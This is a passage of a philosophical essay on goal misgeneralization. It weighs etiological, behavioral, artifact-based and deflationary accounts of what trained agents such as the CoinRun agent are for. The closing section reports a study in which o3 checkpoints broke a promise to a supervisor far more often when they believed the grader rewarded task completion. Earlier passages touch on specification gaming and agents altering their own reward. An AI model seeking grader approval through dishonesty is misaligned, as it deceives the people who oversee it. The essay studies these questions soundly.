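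The causal test works fairly well against the proposal that the function was to "reach the right-hand end". Unlike the wall, which played no part in earning points, reaching the end did help the agent earn them, so it's reasonable to say that running right was partly for reaching the end. But reaching the end helped only because the coin was there. Had the researchers moved the coin during training, reaching the end would have stopped earning points. The more cautious description gives the behavior a chain of functions, in which moving right was for reaching the end and reaching the end was for getting the coin. After the change, the agent still performed the earlier parts of the chain but usually failed at the last. There is still a gap between function and behavior, but this description makes it easier to see why someone watching the agent would say that it was succeeding at something.

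Taking the same test a step further creates a problem for the defender. Running right will not be reinforced if the coin stays in training but gives no reward, but it will be if the coin is removed and touching the wall gives 10 points. The reasoning that favored the coin over the wall therefore also favors reward over the coin.

Goode and Griffiths raised this problem for biology in the 1990s, and Artiga sets out their argument. Frogs would not have evolved to catch flies if flies had done nothing for their fitness. They would have evolved to catch something else that did. So if this kind of test determines what the frog's detector represents, it represents "fitness-enhancing thing", and so does every other evolved detector. By the same test, every feature that reinforcement learning has stabilized would have the function of raising reward. That may be true in some sense, but it would not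 distinguish a feature for jumping from a feature for recognizing enemies.

Goode and Griffiths conclude that such descriptions belong to different levels and don't compete. In their view, a polar bear's coat was selected for being warm, and being warm was how it enhanced fitness, just as being red is a way of being colored. Artiga thinks the comparison fails. Nothing can be red without being colored, so no experiment could separate the two, but a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness. Coins and points can also be separated, because a programmer can change how many points a coin is worth. Artiga also objects that Goode and Griffiths make the content of the frog's state depend on the purposes of whoever is studying it. If functions depended on those purposes too, the etiological view would lose one of its main attractions, which is that history rather than observers determines what something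 is for.

A better reply starts from the definition of selection for a trait, which already requires the trait to cause reproductive success. Reward has the corresponding place in training. Saying that training kept a feature because it raised reward adds little to saying that training kept it, and leaves open what the feature did to raise reward. Butlin's account similarly treats the function as the effect and the feedback as the way that effect came to matter. Symons makes a related point about organisms. He says that "fitness maximizing" appears nowhere in their design, and that a mind with only that rule would be like a chess program with only the rule "win".

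This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the roles the theory gives its terms. No further experiment on coins and points would support it, and an opponent could decline to treat reward as special. Butlin uses both descriptions, because he gives features the function of producing particular effects and the whole agent the goal of obtaining reward. Another common description, "lower the loss", is less plausible. The training algorithm calculates loss to adjust the network, and nobody calculated it during the test, so an agent with that function could neither have performed it nor failed to.

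In the original CoinRun experiment, it makes no difference whether the function is to get coins or to get reward. The coin was still worth 10 points after it moved, so an agent that missed it served neither function. The choice would matter for an agent that found a way to alter its score directly, because it would raise its reward without getting any coins. The causal test alone would not settle whether that agent's features were performing their function.

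The test can also fail to decide between two features of the rewarded object. In a second version of the maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In trials where the red line did not block the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. If the game rewarded touching the object whatever it looked like, changing the line's color or shape during training would not have changed the reward. Training would then have selected for reaching that object, not for reaching yellow things or lines. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems", which cannot be determined from its training history.

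## The view that a goal is whatever best describes current behavior

The definitions of goal misgeneralization in machine learning are based on behavior: an agent's goal is whatever best describes what it does. On this view, the CoinRun agent competently pursues a goal, something like getting as far right as possible, but it is the wrong goal. The etiological reading is based instead on what training kept the agent's features for. On that reading, the agent has the right function but fails to perform it.

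The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks it reasonable to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps predict what it will do. He calls this taking the "intentional stance" toward the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*, and Langosco and colleagues based their definition on that calculation.

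### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues distinguish two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system responds to its inputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent description gives what the system optimizes, such as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go well, "win the game" is much simpler than a list of the network's weights, even if the network only reacts to the board and never searches ahead. The CoinRun agent's network also only reacts, since it has no memory and turns each screen directly into a move, but it can still count as an agent on this approach.

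Langosco and colleagues call the reward function that the designers trained the agent on the intended objective, R. The behavioral objective, R′, is the different reward function that the agent appears to optimize in the new environment. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two probabilities for a trajectory τ, which is the record of an episode:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

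p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the first line, η_agt(R) is how plausible an observer finds each objective before watching the system, and p_agt(τ | R) is how likely an agent with that objective would be to produce the trajectory. The sum over all the objectives is the agent mixture. The device mixture does the same for devices, each with its own rule d for responding to inputs. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture gives its trajectories there a higher probability, on average, than the device mixture does. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the plausibility of each objective after the observer has seen the behavior:

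η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

In an example with invented probabilities, a character starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at the left-hand end, and moves right four times. The observer considers two objectives equally plausible, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and assumes that an agent makes the best move for its objective 90% of the time. An agent trying to get the coin would make these four moves with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. An agent trying to reach the right-hand end would make them with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The agent mixture is the average of the two, about 0.328.

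The observer also considers two devices. The first moves at random, and the second moves right 90% of the time. Their priors are 90% and 10%. The first would produce the four moves with probability 0.0625 and the second with probability 0.656, so the device mixture gives the moves a probability of about 0.122. The agent mixture gives them a higher probability, and the character has missed the coin, so this is goal misgeneralization. The posterior for "reach the right-hand end" is above 99.9%.

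Langosco and colleagues tested the definition by calculating these mixtures for a 20-by-20 grid rather than for CoinRun. They generated four kinds of trajectory by rule. The first took the shortest path to a goal in its usual place. The second took the shortest path to that place after the goal had moved, which represented goal misgeneralization. The third, a capability failure, wandered at random for 50 steps unless it came across a memorized path. The fourth, a robust policy, went straight to the goal wherever it was. With equal prior odds, the method gave a probability of about 7% that the system was an agent for the capability failure and 99.99% for the other three. The misgeneralizing trajectories were several million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture.

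This is a fairly easy test, because the researchers wrote the trajectories to be clear examples of each kind. The comparison also favored agents, because the agent models used the character's row and column, while the devices used only the type of square in front of it. A table listing one move for each square would have reproduced the misgeneralizing paths exactly, but the set of devices didn't include any. The experiment shows that the formula can sort clear cases, given a suitable set of alternatives.

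### Capabilities and consistent goals

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using a reward function or a prior. A model's behavior in some setting is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. A model is capable of a task in a setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning could mean rewriting the prompt or training on a little more data. Shah and colleagues describe this account of capability as provisional. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

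The requirement that the model be capable of pursuing the intended goal adds to Langosco and colleagues' definition. It excludes an agent that runs skilfully past a coin because its camera cannot detect coins. The CoinRun agent probably meets the requirement, but nobody has shown this directly, since Langosco and colleagues trained new agents on randomly placed coins instead of retraining the old one.

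The two definitions also differ on what happened when the coin moved. In the training levels, the agent's behavior fit both getting coins and reaching the right-hand end, so by Shah and colleagues' definition it had both goals. In the test levels it had only one, although the network was the same. Langosco and colleagues' posterior suggests instead that the agent had one objective all along and that moving the coin revealed which. Shah and colleagues' definition is safer because it ascribes only what an observer can check, but for the same reason it implies nothing about what the agent would do in a third environment.

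Their definition also covers systems that did not learn the task by reinforcement. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to give the value of an expression once all its variables were known. The prompt included ten example dialogues in which a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknown variables, such as "x + y − 3", and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied "6". Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

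The etiological view has more trouble with this case. The ten dialogues did not change Gopher's weights, and no feedback on its answers made some of its habits last longer than others. Any functions its features had came from earlier training to predict text. By that standard, "What's 6?" may even be a success, because it continues the pattern of the ten dialogues quite well.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in June 2026, contains a much stricter definition. It treats an agent as a mapping from every possible distribution of situations to a policy, and calls the agent robustly capable on some distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them. Suppose developers train an agent on the objective U. The agent misgeneralizes on new distributions if two conditions hold:

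1. On the training distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to U.
2. On the new distributions, it is robustly capable with respect to some other objective Ũ, and its policies are very suboptimal with respect to U.

The paper uses this definition to prove an impossibility result. Suppose that U and Ũ have the same optimal policies throughout training but diverge substantially elsewhere, and that the training method might produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Then it might produce one that misgeneralizes. The proof does not establish how likely this is, and real training methods favor some of these agents over others. The definition is also hard for real systems to satisfy because it requires optimal policies. An agent that occasionally died on its way to the coin would not qualify, however reliably it ignored coins elsewhere.

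### More goals than the behavior can separate

In practice, the behavioral approach lets anyone who can run a system test what goal it appears to have, even without a record of its training. It also assigns a perfect mimic of the CoinRun agent the same goal as the original, which avoids the odd result that two networks with identical behavior differ in whether they are failing. Further tests can also overturn a proposed goal, as the test with the permeable wall did for the idea that the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall.

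But other goals will always fit the same behavior. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, repeat a classic result about inferring rewards from behavior. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, because every action is optimal when no outcome is better than any other. A good fit therefore can't identify a goal by itself, and researchers have to add a further condition. Langosco and colleagues use a prior over objectives, while Shah and colleagues choose examples in which the model gets a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task.

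It is unclear how finely to describe even a non-trivial goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse running toward cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger. Each extra condition makes a new goal, and they see no general way to tell whether an animal or a program has the goal with the condition or without it. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This ambiguity matters less when the competing goals differ only in situations that never arise. For example, a designer who wants the CoinRun agent to collect coins doesn't need to know whether it is trying to reach the end of the level or just to move as far right as possible, unless it will play levels that continue past the usual end.

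The best description of a system's behavior can also differ from its reward function when the environment has not changed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better its actions can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing some goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right and moves toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

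In one experiment, they enlarged the rewarded region of a small grid from one square to four along each of two edges, and scored policies that were optimal for each version. As the region grew, the policies' scores for the true reward fell because success became easier to achieve by accident, but their scores for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The optimal policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares described them better than the true reward did. A difference between R and R′ is therefore a fault only where pursuing R′ earns little of R.

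### Habits and frames

The CoinRun agent's behavior might not need a goal to explain it, since a person can have a habit of turning left out of the front door without wanting to go left. Orseau and colleagues examined similar cases by moving a triangle around a grid that contained four colored balloons. When the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, their method still classified it as an agent. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the method classified it as a device. A simple rule about turning describes the wall-follower better than saying that it "wants to avoid walls", though they admit that saying so is tempting. However, their method did not consider avoiding walls as a possible goal, because the only goals available to their agents were the four balloons.

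Running right and jumping over obstacles looks at least as much like following walls as like seeking a balloon. Whether it counts as a habit or a goal depends partly on the priors. In the invented corridor, raising the prior for the "move right" device from 10% to 50% raises the device mixture to about 0.359, above the agent mixture's 0.328. The same four moves then count as a habit, and by Langosco and colleagues' definition the case is no longer goal misgeneralization. Observing more behavior would help distinguish the two. In a level where the only route to the right-hand end began by going left, an agent seeking the end would turn back, while one with a habit of running right would get stuck.

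Researchers also disagree about what to compare goals with. Langosco and colleagues use reactive devices, and MacDermott and colleagues use random guessing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies and measures how much more likely the observed policy is under the more goal-directed one. These choices can give conflicting results for the same system. For example, Orseau and colleagues classify a system that runs in circles as a device. But if the researcher treats a system's moves themselves as the possible goal, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives the maximum score to any system whose moves are fully predictable, a weakness they point out.

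Abel and colleagues think some such dependence is unavoidable. They argue that an observer can attribute agency to a system only relative to a frame, a set of prior decisions about where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" perfectly, and an observer would need a further principle to rule that goal out. Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose one. Some choices lead to better predictions than others, and they mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing.

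Someone who knew why the thermostat's makers built it would call it broken. Dennett calls this way of thinking the design stance, in which people predict what a system will do from what its designers made it to do. Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside in a footnote. As a result, the formalism that Langosco and colleagues took from them has no term for a system's purpose and cannot by itself distinguish a broken thermostat from a working one with an unusual goal.

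Another limitation is that any goal ascribed from behavior depends on the situations in which the system has been observed. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure applies only to the distribution on which they take it. They suggest that a "true" goal would still predict behavior after the distribution shifted, while a spurious one would predict it only on a particular distribution, and they leave distinguishing the two to later work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well may help a system with other goals achieve them. Both papers suggest examining the network's internals as well as its behavior.

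### What makes a goal the intended one

Watching an agent may show that its behavioral objective is to go right, but not that this objective is wrong. To establish that, each definition compares the behavior with something from the agent's past. Langosco and colleagues use the training reward R, Shah and colleagues use the scoring function by which training selected the model, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the training objective U. Under the behavioral view, we can therefore ascribe a goal without the agent's history, but we need that history to classify a case as goal *mis*generalization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise combines a lesson the model has learned with a judgment that it is wrong when it describes a model that draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data". The lesson that coins are always on the right was correct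 for the data the agent had.

Using the training reward as the standard assumes that it still applies in the new environment. Langosco questions this in a comment on Soares's essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, calling the definition "flawed in many ways" and considering it "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". Langosco adds that an agent's goal might concern things absent from the training environment, in which case no reward function over that environment could express it. But Langosco knows of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

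In CoinRun the extension is easy, because the coin is worth the same wherever it is. Soares's essay includes a harder case, in which an AI system learns to make people happy by telling jokes and buying flowers, and later locks them in cells and fills them with opiates. Langosco would say that the designers specified the wrong objective, not that the goal misgeneralized, because the system is still doing well on its training objective. That is right if the reward for happiness counts drugged prisoners as happy. But if the reward came from people rating jokes and flowers, it is not obvious that it gives the cells any score, so neither diagnosis is clearly right.

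In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes defines the "mis" in "misgeneralization" by what the programmer intended. When code does something unexpected, a programmer says it did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what she had planned. This standard would settle the case of the cells, since no one who rewarded jokes and flowers had opiates in mind. It would also settle whether the agent that learned to reach yellow lines should go for a yellow gem or a red line, which its training reward left open. But it replaces the reward with the designers' intentions, which the training process may never have recorded.

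## The view that designers and users set the function

Byrnes's standard is what the programmer intended, which is close to how people ordinarily judge tools. A corkscrew that cannot open bottles is a bad corkscrew because people make and buy corkscrews to open bottles. On a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an artifact is something people make intentionally for some purpose. Trained networks seem to qualify. Nobody chose the CoinRun agent's individual weights, but Langosco and colleagues did set out to train an agent to collect coins.

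If the purposes of designers and users set the agent's function, goal misgeneralization is a gap between what these people want the agent to do and what it is disposed to do. On this view, training history explains how the gap arose, but running past a coin is a failure because people wanted the agent to collect it.

The choice between the etiological reading and the artifact view hardly matters in the original experiment, because the researchers both wanted the agent to collect coins and rewarded it for doing so. The two views give different results when people reward one thing and want another, as in specification gaming. A system that exploits a badly written reward may be doing exactly what training kept its features for. But it still doesn't do what its builders wanted, so on the artifact view it has the same kind of fault as the CoinRun agent, with a different cause.

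The artifact view also makes it easier to count Gopher's question "What's 6?" as a mistake, which is hard to do on the etiological reading. Anyone who wrote the prompt to get expressions evaluated would have no use for the question.

Philosophers disagree about whose purposes determine a system's function, and about whether purposes determine it at all. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) distinguishes accounts of function based on designers' intentions, on users' practices and goals, on a part's role in a larger system (such as a spam filter's role in managing email), and on a history of selection and use.

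### Deployment functions

The term "deployment function" comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, which combines designers' and users' purposes in one account. The conference program of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026) lists Iwan Williams as the author. A year earlier, Williams used training history to decide whether a language model's answer "Warsaw" was a success or a failure, so the paper is partly a change of approach.

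Metasemantics is the study of what gives something its meaning, and the paper is about what the internal states of AI models represent. A pattern of activity in a language model might represent grapefruits and governments, for example, or only words and sentence structures. Williams starts from theories on which an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. Williams keeps this link but replaces etiological functions with deployment functions. The paper does not discuss goal misgeneralization, so using it to judge an agent that runs past a coin extends Williams's account.

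That step depends mainly on the definition for whole systems. Under this definition, a system's deployment function is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training task was to predict the next token.

Functions set by designers and users depend on human intentions, which are already about things, so they can't explain how anything came to be about something in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about theories of the human mind, which would be circular if they relied on such functions. But an account that covers only AI systems can take human intentions for granted.

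Williams sets three requirements for an account of function. It should be normative, meaning that a part can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Cummins's account rules out such failure. It should also allow for misrepresentation, which occurs when a part that is supposed to carry some information fails to carry it. Williams grants that etiological functions meet both requirements, so the case for deployment functions depends on the third, explanatory relevance.

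Researchers attribute representations to parts of a model because they want to predict its failures, reduce its bad behavior and build more useful models. Williams calls these concerns "largely ahistorical". Williams thinks researchers typically want to explain how a model performs the tasks people use it for now, which may not be the tasks that training rewarded.

This view seems right about what counts as a failure. A hospital that uses a model to read scans needs to know when the model will misread them, whatever it was trained to do. The view is less clearly right about explanation. Williams cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey and colleagues, for the field's practical goals, but that paper also says researchers take networks apart to explain how they generalize. Generalization relates what a system learned in training to what it does elsewhere, so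 a good explanation will often mention the training data. For the CoinRun agent, it would mention that the coin always sat beside the wall during training. Williams could accept this and still deny that the training data determine the standard for judging the agent.

### Parts that nobody designed

An engineer who puts a spring into a machine intends it to do a particular job, and that intention can give the spring its function. Nobody places the parts of a neural network this way. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) points out that networks develop specialized roles their designers often did not anticipate. Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks therefore lack functions derived from intentions. According to Williams, Hurshman's argument is that engineers don't have the beliefs about these components that such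 intentions would require.

Williams replies that intentions can give a component its function indirectly. A component has the component-level deployment function F if it contributes to the system's deployment function G by doing F. It can have this function without anyone knowing that it exists, provided someone wants the system to do G.

The example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates make it survive. Williams therefore contends that forming plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, a feature of the CoinRun agent could have the function of detecting enemies because detecting them helps the agent get coins, even if no researcher ever finds the feature.

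The concrete example is a good answer to Hurshman but a weaker objection to the etiological theory. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipe because walls made with it lasted, and the walls lasted because of the plates. In that case, the minerals have an etiological function too. The two theories would disagree only about the first wall. On Williams's account, its minerals already had the function of forming plates. On the etiological theory they did not, because nobody had yet kept using the recipe for anything the minerals did.

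It is also unclear what happens to a component's function when the component stops helping. Suppose one feature of the CoinRun agent makes it run right, but the coin is now on a high ledge and the agent runs under it. If having a function requires helping the agent get the coin in this level, the feature has no coin-related function here and isn't failing at one. If it requires only helping in general, someone has to decide which levels to include. Including the training levels gives the feature a clear function but brings training history back into the standard. If only the levels where people now run the agent are included, the answer is less clear, because the character starts at the far left and running right still helps a little by bringing it closer to most coins.

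Williams says that a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution. This definition avoids the problem only if something other than history determines what is characteristic. Hughes (2009), in *An artifact is to use*, suggests comparing an artifact with others of its type, and says it malfunctions if it cannot perform as well as normal ones. That would work for a bad batch of concrete, but every copy of the CoinRun network runs past the coin in the same way, so none performs worse than a normal copy.

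Even the researchers closest to this question have not settled it. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research program whose members include Williams, still lists the role of user and designer intentions in shaping components' functions among its research questions.

### The coin-slot machine in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) describes the "two-bitser", a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, and it accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state. According to Dennett, only the shared intention of its designers, builders, owners and users makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

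Somebody then installs the device in Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 look different from American quarters, but they have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device therefore accepts both coins. In the United States, accepting a quarter was correct and accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake, but in Panama the reverse is true, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

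A game studio could repurpose the CoinRun agent in a similar way. Suppose the studio wants to check that players can cross its new levels, where coins lie in all sorts of places. The studio, which has no interest in the coins, runs a copy of the agent and watches whether the character reaches the right-hand end.

| What happens in a level | For someone who wants coins | For someone who wants levels finished |
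|---|---|---|
| The agent misses the coin and reaches the end | Failure | Success |
| The agent hits the coin by accident halfway along | Success | Failure |
| An enemy kills the agent | Failure | Failure |
| The agent reaches a coin at the end, as in training | Success | Success |

Taking the coin ends a level, so a coin in the agent's path spoils the studio's test. Such coins are to the studio's agent what American quarters are to the vending machine in Panama. Otherwise, the agent now does nearly everything the studio wants. On the artifact view, most of the gap between its function and its disposition has closed, although its weights are the same and it is no better at finding coins.

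Dennett says that Jerry Fodor dismissed the vending machine as irrelevant, arguing that artifacts have only the meaning they derive from people. They disagreed about whether human minds are different, but both accepted that what counts as an error by the machine depends on its users. The artifact view therefore starts from a widely shared premise. Still, a philosopher could accept that premise for vending machines and hesitate to apply it to a trained network, because the network acquired its responses through feedback on its own behavior.

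Dennett's view of the machine's first day in Panama also gives the etiological theory some support. He agrees with Millikan that whether the machine is correct to accept its first quarter-balboa depends on how it got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise selected it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If someone sent it there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones count only after the relevant authorities have noticed that it is useful and put it to work. Choosing a device for what it can do is a form of selection, so an etiologist can accept everything Dennett says about Panama and add that the studio selected the CoinRun agent in the same way.

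### Sudden changes and conflicting purposes

If the studio takes over the agent on Monday night, the agent has a different function on Tuesday morning. Such changes are normal for ordinary artifacts. Old cannons, for example, have been reused as bollards without any change to the iron. Hoffmann, Lichtenberger and Schulz (2026) assume in *The temporalities of artifacts* that an artifact's functions can coexist or change during its existence.

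Williams's account is about representation, where sudden change is harder to accept. Suppose some activity in the agent's network rises near the end of a level. If it helps the studio by carrying information about where the level ends, then on Tuesday it represents where the level ends, whatever it represented on Monday. Fodor could accept a similar change in a vending machine because he thought the machine meant nothing by itself anyway. Someone who thinks that a language model really does represent governments may be reluctant to say that a new customer can change what it represents.

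Another worry is that owners could get rid of failures by changing their minds. An owner whose agent keeps missing coins might announce that it was always meant for finishing levels. The announcement alone would not change the deployment function, which depends on what people actually design, deploy or use a system to do. But an owner who sincerely stopped wanting coins would close the gap without changing the network. That seems fine for the studio, but less so for a system that harms people who neither own nor use it, because the definition leaves out what those people want.

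Users can also give a device a purpose it cannot serve. If someone deploys a chatbot to predict lottery numbers, then by Williams's definition the chatbot has the function of predicting them and fails to perform it. Dennett is stricter, and limits a device's new purposes to ones that the laws of physics ensure it "would reliably serve". This limit rules out predicting the lottery, but it also rules out a new function for the CoinRun agent. The agent does not reliably get coins in levels where they are scattered about, so running it there to get coins could not give it that function. We would have to appeal to its original design to say that it was failing.

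People who share a system may disagree about what it is for. A company may design a chatbot to refuse requests for dangerous instructions, while a user wants it to provide them. When the chatbot refuses, it serves the company's purpose but not the user's. Williams's definition joins "design", "deploy" and "use" with an "or", so the chatbot has both functions. This is not a contradiction as long as we say whose purpose we mean, but it also means that anyone who says "the system failed" must specify for whom.

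Even the original CoinRun experiment has this ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to find out whether a skilful agent would pursue the wrong goal. In one sense they were using the agent to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, and it served that purpose well when it missed the coin. A defender of the artifact view would say that this was the experiment's purpose and that the agent's own purpose was still to get coins, much as a car in a crash test is still a vehicle for driving. That reply is sensible, but it puts what the agent was designed for ahead of what it was used for in the test.

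A general rule that the maker's purpose takes priority would settle many of these conflicts. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes a family of theories on which an artifact is whatever its original author intended it to be. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the related claim that something belongs to a kind of artifact only if its maker intended to make something of that kind and succeeded. By contrast, Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, considers it a fatal mistake to derive an artifact's function from its maker's intentions. The rule would also reverse the conclusion about the two-bitser in Panama, since its makers wanted it to detect American quarters.

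### Why the mechanism exists

An etiologist can accept all this about corkscrews and vending machines but still object that use comes too late to set a function. On the etiological theory, a thing's function has to help explain why the thing is there, and the studio's wish to have levels finished had no effect on the agent's weights.

Designers have a stronger claim to set the function than later users do. Dennett says of the two-bitser that nobody would have bothered to make it without the purpose of detecting quarters. Similarly, the CoinRun agent would not exist if nobody had wanted to train one to get coins. But the researchers' wishes influenced the weights only through the reward rule and the training levels. If they had wanted an agent that finished levels but had still given 10 points for each coin, with the same levels and the same random numbers, training would have produced exactly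 the same network. If they had wanted an agent that got coins but had mistakenly rewarded something else, training would probably have produced a different network.

A defender of the artifact view can answer that explaining where a thing came from is different from saying what it is for. When someone picks up a river stone to drive in tent pegs, the river explains the stone's shape, but the stone is now for hammering. That is a fair point about the stone, but the stone had no earlier function, because the river didn't preserve its shape because of any effect that shape had. If training did give the agent's features a function, the studio's purpose is not the only candidate for what those features are for.

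The disagreement shrinks if the studio keeps the agent for long enough. On the "modern history" versions of the etiological theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, recent selection determines an item's function. A penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, even though natural selection favored its ancestors' forelimbs for flight. If the studio runs the agent for years, copies it to new machines and deletes rival agents that finish fewer levels, the agent survives because it finishes levels, and an etiologist can say that finishing them has become its function. But the studio has only chosen between whole networks, and the arrangement of weights inside this one still comes from its training on coins.

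## The view that training shapes behavior without setting a standard

On a fourth view, the deflationary one, nothing is wrong with the agent that runs past a coin. Rewards for getting coins shaped its weights, and those weights make it run to the right wherever the coin is. That history explains the agent's behavior but doesn't give it anything it was supposed to do. The agent failed only by the standard of the researchers, who wanted it to get coins. Deflationists accept that this gives the researchers a reason to be disappointed, but they reject the artifact view's claim that people's wishes give the agent a function.

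Much of the case for this view comes from Turner's 2022 essay, although the essay is about how to forecast an AI system's behavior, not about functions.

### Reward as reinforcement

*Reward is not the optimization target* treats a reward function as a schedule for changing the network, whereas people who train reinforcement learners often treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Reward shaping, in which designers add points for progress to speed up learning, fits this description well. If Langosco and colleagues had given the agent a tenth of a point for every step toward the coin, nobody would have concluded that they valued the steps themselves.

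Turner also predicts that agents trained this way mostly won't come to value reward for its own sake. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learned what the button does and reward were its aim, it would try to seize the button. Turner expects that it wouldn't, because plans about the button played no part in earning the earlier rewards, so training never strengthened them. A robot that cared about clearing up trash would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that cared about pressing buttons.

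The CoinRun agent could not have aimed directly at its points, because its network receives pixels and the points go to the training program. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent did receive its past reward as an input, but it followed the anti-expert despite repeated penalties.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue it, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly pursue that. Selection for reward is also selection for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, Turner says that training selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. Sober would call that selection *of* reaching red objects and reserve selection *for* the property that earned the reward. Turner's looser usage doesn't weaken the forecast,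 because a tendency to approach red things and a tendency to approach the goal would earn the same reward in those conditions.

Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. After enough repetitions, a large reward anywhere in the table affects choices everywhere else. Turner remarks that a person who learned this way would be bound to cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. But a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so real learners can't be as thorough as the theorems assume.

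The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputed the forecast, arguing against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about which algorithms the forecast covers. A system that plans by predicting the reward of each possible move uses an estimate of reward when it acts, but Turner later restricted his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which excludes such systems.

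### Models that track their graders

Language models are a harder case for the forecast. Their pretraining data includes text about reward and grading, so they may already have representations of reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay had not analyzed this case, and he has since come to think reward-seeking is more likely because of this pretraining.

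In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They used checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

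A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a grader's approval something like an aim. It doesn't show that the model valued approval for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues' measure also counts models that seek approval as a means to something else.

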